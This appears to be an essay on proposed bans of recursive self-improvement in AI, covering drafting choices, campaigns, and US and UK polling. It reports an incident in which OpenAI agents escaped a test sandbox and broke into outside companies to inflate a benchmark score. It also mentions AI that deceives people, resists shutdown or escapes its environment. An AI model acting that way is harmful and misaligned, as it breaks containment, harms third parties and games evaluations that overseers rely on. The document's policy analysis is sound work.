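# Simple bans on self-improving AI: public understanding, political support and survival in law

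## What a ban on self-improving AI would forbid, and the case for keeping it simple

A ban on self-improving AI is a proposed law that would stop companies from using AI to do a substantial part of the work of building better AI systems, including its own successors. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, or RSI, when it repeats and each improved system helps build the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to far outdo people at every intellectual task could also outdo them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, as Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Calls for a law are recent, and some of the people making them want a very short one because they expect a one-sentence rule to be easier to explain, pass and defend than technical limits that tighten gradually.

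As an example of what such a law would cover, suppose a lab has just finished a model called Version 5. The lab runs thousands of copies of it as agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some agents write the software that prepares the data and runs the training. Others propose changes to the training method, test each one on a small model and keep those that work. After a few weeks, the agents combine the changes they kept and start a large training run. A manager approves the computing budget. The run produces Version 6, which the lab then uses to build Version 7.

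Real labs have come part of the way to self-improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. It also describes a group of Claude agents that worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling on the task, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. No Claude model had yet designed and trained its successor alone. By the autumn, Anthropic was warning prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's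 *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Self-improvement therefore comes in degrees, and labs already do some of it. Anyone drafting a law against it must either set a limit or forbid all of it.

### Flat bans, conditional bans and graduated limits

A flat ban forbids an activity outright, with no thresholds, licences or degrees. In a statute it might read: "No person or entity may use an AI system to design, train or improve another AI system." Taken literally, that sentence would outlaw routine daily work at the leading labs, but also a student's use of a chatbot to debug a small neural network. Limiting the ban to AI systems that do "a substantial part of the work" would exempt the student, but someone would then have to measure whether the AI's share was substantial.

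A conditional ban ends once a stated condition is met, such as proof of safety or approval by an agency. The sample sentence would become conditional with this ending: "... until the Agency has issued safety rules and approved the work." *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act takes this form. The strictness of such a law depends almost entirely on the condition. The ban is flat in practice if nobody can meet the condition, and it amounts to a licensing scheme if the agency approves every applicant. Anthropic, which wants the world to have the option of a pause, similarly says that a credible pause needs agreement on what triggers it, what ends it and who judges.

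Graduated limits are rules that become more demanding as a system's measured capability, size or autonomy increases. Such a rule, with invented figures, might read: "A developer whose AI systems complete more than a quarter of its research without human review shall report monthly to the Agency; above one half, the developer shall hold a licence." A bipartisan House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would provide for measurement but set no limits. Federal evaluators could ask developers how much AI-driven development happens without human review, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

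The Ban RSI campaign, which holds rallies in California, has a two-word demand, but the rule it proposes is more complicated. On the campaign's website, under the heading *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7*, the organisers say they would prefer to bar large AI companies from using any AI more powerful than today's for AI research. They suggest a capability index and cost as possible measures. They would still allow powerful AI for monitoring and for safety research that clearly adds no power. The proposal therefore includes a threshold and a carve-out, meaning an exemption for a named user, purpose or activity. The organisers concede that AI already helps to build AI and that the question is one of degree, but they defend today's level as "a simple point to coordinate on". That is a fair defence, since a fixed line is simpler than a sliding scale, but somebody would still have to measure which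 AI systems exceed it.

### Banning an activity and banning a result

Many of the best-known proposals target superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A ban on self-improving AI would instead target an activity that may be one way of reaching that result.

Under a ban on the activity, inspectors would check what work a lab's AI agents had done, and the lab could break the law even if its model was mediocre. A ban on the result would require them to check what the finished system can do, and a lab could automate all its research as long as the system stayed below the capability limit. In principle, a lab could also reach superintelligence with human researchers alone without violating a ban on self-improvement.

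Ban RSI's organisers would start by banning the activity of self-improvement because, they argue, nobody knows where superhuman AI begins, and a pause right at that threshold would be fragile. But a ban on the activity would also reach into ordinary engineering. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software errors a thousand times rarer. Inspectors would regularly have to decide whether such work counts as improving an AI system or maintaining a product.

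Polls and bills often combine the two, probably because Good's argument links them, with people fearing the activity because of the result. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A British bill would ban dangerous systems and curb their precursors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The polling in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concerned a ban on systems more powerful than today's, which is a cap on capability and fits neither description.

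Even the result, superintelligence, has no agreed definition. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, counts a system as superintelligent if it can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, requires only that a system match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Poll support for delaying superintelligence doesn't show whether voters would allow Claude to write training code.

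### How the demand entered politics

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposed a rule of "No AIs improving other AIs" in its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*. One reader said in an online discussion of the plan that the rule would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The plan circulated mostly among specialists.

The wider public first encountered a call to ban superintelligence, the possible result of self-improving AI. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a conditional ban, prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can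 do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent signatory quoted by Hardin in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

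AI companies did much to make self-improvement a political subject in 2026. Anthropic's June report came with a plan to engage lawmakers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

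On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to control the pace of such research. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace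 the Frontier*.

The statement is good evidence that people inside the labs take RSI seriously, but weak evidence that they would accept a law against it. The signatories asked no company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of losing control of AI, criticised the statement as "softpedaling" in a commentary that Mowshowitz reprints. The House members who presented a bill as a direct response to the statement chose monitoring rather than a ban.

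Proposals for bans followed in September. On the 3rd, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged limits on RSI, and a coalition of civil-society groups asked governments to set a common, independently verified threshold in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Khanna's plan became public on the 28th. On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, about a hundred people stood outside its San Francisco offices with giant letters spelling BAN RSI.

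### Where the main organisations stand

The Future of Life Institute has moved from seeking to restrict a result towards seeking to restrict an activity, recursive self-improvement (RSI). In September 2026 its policy director, Brakel, called on countries to press companies to limit RSI until researchers have found out how to make it safe (*We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, 2026). By November its president, Anthony Aguirre, had asked Anthropic to stop its drive for RSI at once and to push for binding legislation that would make competitors stop too, in remarks the institute published.

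ControlAI still focuses on superintelligence. Its founder, Miotti, argues for an international treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). The organisation wants a "trust, but verify" regime to enforce the prohibition, and it opposes a US ban on new data centres because it thinks that would not stop superintelligence (*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*). Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, would begin with a national law and build a coalition of states from there. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he starts by contrasting superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons, which cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or resist shutdown.

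The AI Policy Institute bases its case for mandatory safety and security standards on its polling, in which respondents preferred such standards to either a ban or no regulation. The standards it described would address extreme risks, such as AI that helps create bioweapons or evades human control.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes bans altogether. On the day of the Sanders–Casar announcement, its president, Daniel Castro, responded that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, that safety work should proceed alongside development, and that China will not stop because the United States does (ITIF, 2026). Castro was criticising a ban on future advances in general. Ban RSI's organisers say that under their version progress could continue at its current pace and merely stop accelerating, which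 somewhat weakens the argument about lost benefits. The argument about China still applies, because a rival can automate research in secret. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Ban RSI's organisers would ideally have a treaty, but answer that somebody has to take the first step.

### Five claims for simplicity

The case for a simple ban consists of five claims, which follow the rule from campaign slogan to enacted law. Each claim is open to an obvious doubt. Graduated limits have to pass the same tests.

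1. People understand a flat ban. "AI may not build AI" needs no glossary, while a rule about autonomy scores needs an explanation before anyone can have an opinion on it. The doubt is that Salvaggio can reasonably ask what the "self" in self-improvement is, and listeners who nod at the slogan may each have a different rule in mind.

2. Understanding brings support. Someone who grasps that companies are using AI to build stronger AI, which nobody knows how to control reliably, will want the practice stopped. Yet a person can understand the danger perfectly well and prefer another remedy, such as mandatory standards.

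3. Support brings votes. A yes-or-no question lets voters see where their representative stands, and lets the representative take credit for the answer. But large majorities may move few legislators when an issue has low salience, meaning that it matters little to voters compared with other issues when they vote.

4. Legal text can carry the plain meaning. On this view a court or an inspector can apply a short prohibition much as an ordinary reader understands it. The trouble is that drafters must define "AI system", "improve" and perhaps "substantial", and the degrees that the slogan left out may return through the definitions.

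5. A flat text is harder to erode. An exception to "no" is easy to spot, whereas an agency can move a threshold from one number to another and few people outside will notice. Campaigners can point to Anthropic's own safety policy, from which, the Future of Life Institute complains, the company removed key tripwires for RSI in 2026. That policy was voluntary, however, and a law against something the labs do every day would give them a stronger motive to seek exemptions.

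## What the public understands of a ban and of graduated limits

When campaigners claim that people understand a flat ban, they mean that people understand it better than a rule with thresholds. The sample flat ban is a single sentence:

> No person or entity may use an AI system to design, train or improve another AI system.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a real law whose demands depend on the size of the model and of the company. An honest one-sentence version of its main duties would be:

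> A company that has trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million last year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

The ban uses almost no specialist vocabulary. A reader has to know that companies "train" AI systems and that one AI system can do some of the work of building another. Understanding SB 53 requires much more knowledge. The reader has to know that an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and that only very large training runs reach 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The reader also needs some idea of which AI companies earn more than $500 million and what the state counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical incident. Few people outside the industry would know all of this.

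The comparison flatters the ban, though, because it sets something close to a slogan beside something close to a statute. SB 53 has a slogan too: "The biggest AI companies must publish their safety plans and report serious accidents." That is about as easy to follow as the ban. It leaves out the numbers, but then the ban leaves out any definition of "improve". Even a graduated rule on self-improvement itself shrinks to a sentence: "The more of its research a lab hands over to AI, the more permission it needs." A lab that has automated 45% of its research couldn't tell from this what it has to do, but a voter would get the idea. (SB 53 doesn't restrict AI research at all, so the comparison concerns only wording.)

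### Is a ban an "easy" issue?

People can react to some proposals without studying them. Carmines and Stimson (1980), in *The Two Faces of Issue Voting*, separated "easy" issues, which voters answer by gut reaction, from "hard" ones, which require voters to work out which policy would get them what they want. Cizmar (2011), in *"Easy Issues" in American Politics*, sets out their tests. An easy issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has long been on the political agenda.

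Carmines and Stimson found that people who vote on easy issues are no more sophisticated (educated, informed and politically active) than people who don't vote on issues at all. If a ban on self-improving AI is an easy issue, its campaigners could reach people who will never read a policy paper. But a firm answer on an easy issue is poor evidence of understanding, since giving one takes no particular knowledge.

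The ban works well as a symbol because most people can picture machines that build better machines, and "AI may not build AI" sounds like a principle.

A ban on self-improving AI does worse on ends and means, because it names a means. Supporters mostly want people to stay in control of AI, and keeping AI out of AI research is one proposed way to achieve that. A ban on superintelligence comes closer to naming the end. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, provides some evidence that Americans find ends easier than means. In February and March, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. This evidence is weak, because the gap is so wide that the two questions may have differed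 in whether they offered "not sure" as an answer.

The ban is clearly too new to meet Carmines and Stimson's test. They had in mind issues that voters had connected with parties and candidates over many years, and bans on AI research entered national politics only in 2026. So far, party loyalty also gives voters little guidance. In Britain, *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) found support for AI regulation equally high among people with left-wing and right-wing views. Americans differ more. In the summer of 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. Those are still majorities of both parties, so voters couldn't work out a position on self-improving AI from their party loyalty.

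Cizmar doubts that any issue is easy by nature. She argues that political leaders and events make an issue easy, though their power to do so has limits. Her main example, which is a good one for ban campaigners, is the American fight in 1896 over whether the country should coin silver as well as gold. Monetary policy is highly technical, but crop prices had been falling since the Civil War, and farmers could see that more money in circulation would raise prices and make their debts easier to pay. William Jennings Bryan told the Chicago convention that the defenders of gold would not "crucify mankind upon a cross of gold", and the dispute led to one of the few major realignments of American parties.

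Voters in 1896 could reason from their own debts, but it's less clear what voters today would reason from in the case of self-improving AI. Residents can see a data centre and may worry about its effect on their electricity bills. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys. Residents can't, however, see an agent adjusting a training run on a lab's servers. Voters might reason from concern about jobs instead, since 58% of respondents expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years. But companies can replace workers with the AI they already have, so the ban would only partly deliver on a campaign promise to protect jobs.

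### Which words people know

Surveys provide little evidence of how many people know the terms superintelligence, recursive self-improvement or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), partly because pollsters who ask about such systems tend to explain them first. For the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 2,000 US adults read short descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI" before they answered. People can't give a useful opinion on a term they don't recognise, but answers given after an explanation show only what people think once they have been briefed, and campaigners can't brief everyone who sees their message. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that a working knowledge of AI in general was more common among graduates and people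 earning over $100,000.

More is known about what people think of when they hear "AI". In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology came to mind first (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, were named by 8%, and 6% named generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

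These pictures matter for a briefly worded ban because readers have to fill in what it leaves out. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT may take "AI improving AI" to mean a chatbot whose answers get better every month, and wonder why anyone would object. Someone who thinks of *The Terminator* may imagine a robot that rewrites its own mind. The ban is mostly about thousands of agents testing small changes to a training method while a manager approves the budget, which neither reader has in mind.

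Americans have become more familiar with AI in general, though perhaps not recently. According to the Pew Research Center, the share who have heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026, and about half of adults still don't use chatbots. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45% of adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier, so people did not feel better informed even though the technology had advanced quickly over that year.

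Such self-ratings are also rather imprecise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their answers on how much they had heard about AI correlated at only 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Some people had presumably heard more by then, but others were probably just guessing differently. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) likewise found that awareness was rising but uneven, and warned that survey results depend heavily on how the question is framed.

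All of these surveys are slightly out of date. The latest interviews ended on 19 July 2026, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside companies, so more people may know about autonomous AI agents now.

A better test of the campaign's vocabulary would let people answer in their own words. The Existential Risk Observatory measures public awareness of AI as an extinction risk by asking respondents to list three events that could wipe out humanity within a century and counting those who name AI, robots or computers. Researchers could similarly ask what AI companies should not be allowed to do. If hardly anyone mentioned AI that builds AI, the ban would still be easy to explain, but campaigners would first have to explain the practice.

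### How the public and politicians talk about AI

British research has come closest to recording people's own words. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the report of the Diffusion UK AI Compass project, draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025. People who were asked to describe AI talked about brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while politicians and other elites talked about journeys, races and war. The most common elite image, AI as a journey or a path forward, made up 2.3% of the public's descriptions.

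A ban is easier to understand when it is stated plainly. "Don't let the machines build the machines" is close to how people already talk, unlike "recursive self-improvement". Protesters spelled out BAN RSI outside Anthropic's offices, but the abbreviation needs explaining, and many office workers know it as repetitive strain injury.

The same project suggests that a message can be plain without calling for a flat rule. Respondents rated five policy messages from moment to moment on a scale of 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring ones named who was responsible, what harm would follow and what should be done. Messages that offered hope without a concrete plan did well at first, but support for them collapsed when people thought them over. The policies tested included copyright protection and safeguards for workers, so the evidence on self-improving AI is only indirect. But a campaign for graduated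 limits could easily write a message like the highest-scoring ones: "OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Make OpenAI get a licence before it automates any more of its research." Listeners can understand that without knowing where the licence threshold lies.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can find a policy easy to follow and still overestimate how well they understand it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002), people were confident that they knew how everyday things such as toilets and combination locks work until they had to explain them.

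Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tried the same thing with politics. They asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies from 1 to 7, explain how two of them would work, and then rate themselves again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45. Among the 87 people who stated their position both before and after explaining, positions also softened, from an average of 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (as strongly for or against as possible).

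The researchers worried that people who had just given a poor explanation might feel obliged to sound more moderate. So the other 111 participants stated their positions only after explaining, when they had no earlier answer to back away from. They averaged 1.19, which was also more moderate than the 1.41.

In a second experiment, with 112 people, some explained how a policy works while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Explaining again moderated people's positions, but listing reasons didn't. In a third experiment, participants received a 20-cent bonus that they could donate to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had tried to explain the policy.

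Later evidence suggests that support for a ban on self-improving AI would not soften if pollsters made people explain how it would work. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran preregistered replications of the original study's second experiment (twice, with 306 and 405 people) and its third (once, with 343). Participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but their positions became no more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, even found the opposite of the original result. Among 5,139 people in Hong Kong, positions were more extreme when people put their understanding into words. Hong Kong had recently been through a bitter political conflict, so this result may not apply in calmer places,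 but it does not support the original finding.

There is decent evidence that explaining a policy makes people less sure they understand it, but poor evidence that it changes what they want. The drop in confidence was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and people had rated their understanding just below the middle of the scale to begin with.

The six policies in Fernbach and colleagues' study included a cap-and-trade scheme, in which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies trade permits, and a flat tax, whose advocates, like those of a ban, appeal to its simplicity. Self-rated understanding fell for all six. None of these studies dealt with AI, but the result gives no reason to expect that a simply worded rule would be an exception.

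Opponents of a ban therefore shouldn't count on support disappearing under questioning. Campaigners can't treat steady support as a sign that people have thought through how the ban would work. Ordinary political conversation is unlikely to show whether they have, because it consists mostly of giving reasons for or against a policy.

Simplicity may have another drawback. *The Cost of Conviction*, the abstract of a research talk, argues that people often come to treat an issue as a matter of sacred values because values are simpler to communicate than consequences. In the studies it describes, this made people more willing to act, but also quicker to feel outrage and less willing to compromise. A ban on self-improving AI is easy to treat this way, which could help bring people out to protest but make exemptions harder to negotiate later.

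### An engineer with a coding tool

Suppose a pollster asks a voter who supports the rule "no AI that improves AI" whether it covers an engineer at an AI lab who uses an AI coding tool. The tool finds a bug in the program that feeds data to a training run, the engineer accepts the fix, and the next model comes out slightly better. Read literally, the rule forbids this. Most voters would probably say it doesn't, because a person was doing a job with a tool and was in charge throughout.

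Now the engineer leaves the tool running overnight. It tries 300 changes to the training method on a small model, and in the morning the engineer picks the best four. A month later the tool picks the four itself and the engineer reads a summary. The voter who excused the bug fix because a person was in charge has to decide whether an engineer who reads a summary is in charge. Another voter might already object to the overnight run, and a third might not object until the engineer stops reading the summaries. All three support the same wording of the ban, but they have started to judge cases by how much of the work the AI does, which is the kind of measurement a flat ban was meant to avoid.

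"Understanding the ban" could mean three things. The first is grasping the slogan, "AI that builds AI is dangerous, so stop it," which takes a few seconds. The second is knowing what the ban covers, which is harder because it means sorting cases like the engineer's the way a court would. The third is being able to tell when a lab has broken the ban, which depends on access as much as intelligence because it requires facts about who or what did the work.

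The polls described here offer no evidence on whether people understand a ban's reach, but a cheap poll could test this. A pollster could describe half a dozen cases, from a student debugging a small neural network to a lab where agents run the whole research programme, and ask supporters of the ban which ones it forbids. If nine in ten agreed on most cases, the campaigners' first claim would look very strong. The engineer's case suggests that people would agree on the cases at either end and split on those in the middle, where much of the work at today's leading labs falls. Pollsters should test supporters of graduated limits in the same way. Those supporters would surely do badly if asked which companies cross 10²⁶ operations, but they would at least know that there was a threshold to look up.

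Some breaches of SB 53 are easier to spot than its wording suggests. Anyone can check online whether a large AI company has published a safety plan, though an outsider can't easily check whether the company follows it. Detecting a breach of the ban would require the lab's internal records of which changes came from agents and who approved them. A ban on every use of AI inside an AI lab would be easier to police, because any AI coding tool on an engineer's screen would break it, but it would also prohibit the bug fix, which the voter never meant to forbid.

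## Support for a ban when it is the only proposal on offer

The campaigners' second claim is that people who understand self-improving AI will want it stopped. The polls they cite mostly use stand-alone questions, in which people say whether they support or oppose one proposal and are offered no alternative. Bans on advanced AI often get 60% to 70% support in this format. But most of these polls concern superintelligence, and only one poll of the public appears to cover a ban on self-improvement itself.

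### A British poll on self-improvement

YouGov polled 2,344 UK adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 63% supported prohibiting AI that could "recursively self-improve".

That wording is ControlAI's paraphrase of the question. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, describes the same item as a ban on AI systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, which is easier to understand. Many people would have to guess what ControlAI's wording means. If respondents saw that wording, some of the 63% supported a rule they couldn't have explained.

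Both versions suggest a single program that upgrades itself, which isn't quite what labs do. When Version 5's agents build Version 6, they are building a separate model. Someone could want to ban a self-upgrading program but have no opinion on agents that build a new model. The interviews also took place almost a year and a half before Anthropic reported that Claude was writing most of its code, so many respondents probably thought self-improvement was a distant possibility.

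YouGov tested other proposals in the same poll:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute | 82% |
| Legal accountability of companies for harm from AI | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| A prohibition on AI that can break out of its environment | 75% |
| Power for the AI Safety Institute to act as a regulator | 74% |
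| A licensing regime | 71% |
| A prohibition on AI that can recursively self-improve | 63% |
| A prohibition on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

Every regulatory measure had more support than the ban on self-improvement. But a ban on AI that can escape had more support than licensing, so people weren't rejecting bans as such. Escape is obviously a malfunction, while people normally want a product to get better, and that may explain much of the 12-point gap between the two bans. The most popular measure was stricter than the word "regime" implies. Perrigo describes it as a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. If no developer could prove that, the law would in effect ban the release of new systems.

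ControlAI's summary gives only the share in support, so the other 37% could be opponents or people with no opinion. An earlier YouGov poll for ControlAI suggests a rough split. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (ControlAI, 2023) reports that in October 2023, 74% of British voters agreed that companies should have to register large training runs, 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. If about 18% also had no opinion on self-improvement, around 19% were opposed, and supporters outnumbered them by about three to one.

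### How exact the 63% is

A sample can differ from the population by chance, which is called sampling error. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people interviewed. Here that is √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 2,344), or about one percentage point. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about two points either way, so the true figure would probably lie between 61% and 65%.

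Sampling error therefore can't explain the majority, which is 13 standard errors above 50%. The three-point lead over the ban on smarter-than-human AI is less certain. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.8 points. The same people answered both questions, which usually makes the margin smaller, but a three-point lead is still a weak basis for a strategy.

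The formula assumes that pollsters drew people at random from the whole population. YouGov draws them from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys. Gallup recruits its panel through random phone numbers and postal addresses, and nobody can volunteer for it. YouGov weights its results to match the population, but weighting on traits such as age and region can't fully correct for whatever makes some people join a survey panel. People who enjoy online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than most, in which case the poll understates support for a ban. They may also follow the news more closely and worry more, in which case it overstates support. The margin of error covers neither possibility, though the distortion would have to be very large to turn 63% into a minority.

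### The Future of Life Institute's American survey

The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online for the Future of Life Institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. This matches the standard formula for 2,000 people split evenly on a question, so it leaves out the extra uncertainty that weighting adds.

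Survey respondents read a short version of Good's intelligence explosion argument, which most voters have never heard. They were told that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and one of the six examples was "improving their own capabilities and designing even better AI systems". They also read that many researchers thought expert-level AI could become superhuman within months or even weeks, because such systems could speed up their own improvement. The description was fairly balanced, as it then mentioned enormous benefits according to proponents and extreme risks according to critics.

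When offered a range of answers on how companies should develop superhuman AI, 64% of respondents chose one of the two most cautious. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that developers could control it and make it safe. So fewer than a third chose something like a flat ban, and slightly more chose a conditional one. According to the Future of Life Institute, a stand-alone question on an "immediate pause" in advanced AI development until developers prove it safe also found 64% support.

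In the same survey, Bryson Gillette listed possible risks of superhuman AI and asked whether each was a good or bad reason not to develop it. For systems improving beyond human intervention, 64% said it was a good reason and 22% a bad one. For both human extinction and AI that becomes impossible to control, 66% said it was a good reason. On a similar list for expert-level AI, 59% called systems improving without human permission a good reason not to build it, the lowest share for any of the six risks. Americans apparently worry about self-improvement about as much as about other dangers of advanced AI, and perhaps slightly less.

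One result seems to support the campaigners' claim that understanding brings support. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% chose one of the two cautious answers on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But two of the quiz questions were whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The correct answer to both was yes, which gave people who already feared AI an advantage. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

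### The tendency to agree

The same survey shows why support for a proposal can be hard to interpret when people are asked about it on its own. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults supported both, although companies can't develop AI slowly while also pausing development. Regulation "like software" also had more support than the pause.

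Many of these people may have been consistent. They disliked how companies were developing AI and would have accepted any of several remedies. Support in a stand-alone question means only that people find a proposal acceptable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

Others may have been agreeing out of habit or politeness, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This may help explain why 39% of the low scorers on the quiz supported unrestricted development, even though their two favourite approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause. It may also partly explain why voters in ControlAI's 2023 poll supported every regulation that YouGov put to them.

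Voters don't support every ban, however. The Argument, an American political magazine, reports that they oppose banning automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing. The first exception could give campaigners some encouragement, because self-improvement at an AI lab is largely the automation of software engineering. But voters may support that ban to protect programmers' jobs in general, rather than because they are concerned about self-improving AI.

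A pollster could measure acquiescence by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, such as "Companies should be free to build AI that improves itself." Suppose 63% of one half agreed that such AI should be banned, but only 52% of the other half disagreed that companies should be free to build it. Support for the ban would then be 11 points lower with the second wording, though still a majority.

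The pause was also one of the three most popular approaches among people without a college degree, people who had never used AI tools and people who said they knew nothing about AI. It didn't make the top three among graduates or weekly users, who preferred forms of regulation. This pattern fits Carmines and Stimson's idea of an easy issue, but it also fits acquiescence, and the survey results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

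### The Sanders–Casar proposal

The strongest result for an actual legislative proposal came on 9 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar announced their proposal. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a temporary pause on advanced AI development combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. For a sample that size, the margin of error on the 68% is about 2.5 points.

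Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The margins of error for each party are wider than for the full sample. If a third of the sample was Republican, the 63% could be off by more than four points, but even 58% would be a comfortable majority. Republican support was surprisingly high for a proposal from two of the most left-wing members of Congress. If the question didn't mention Sanders, though, that support could drop once voters learned whose bill it was.

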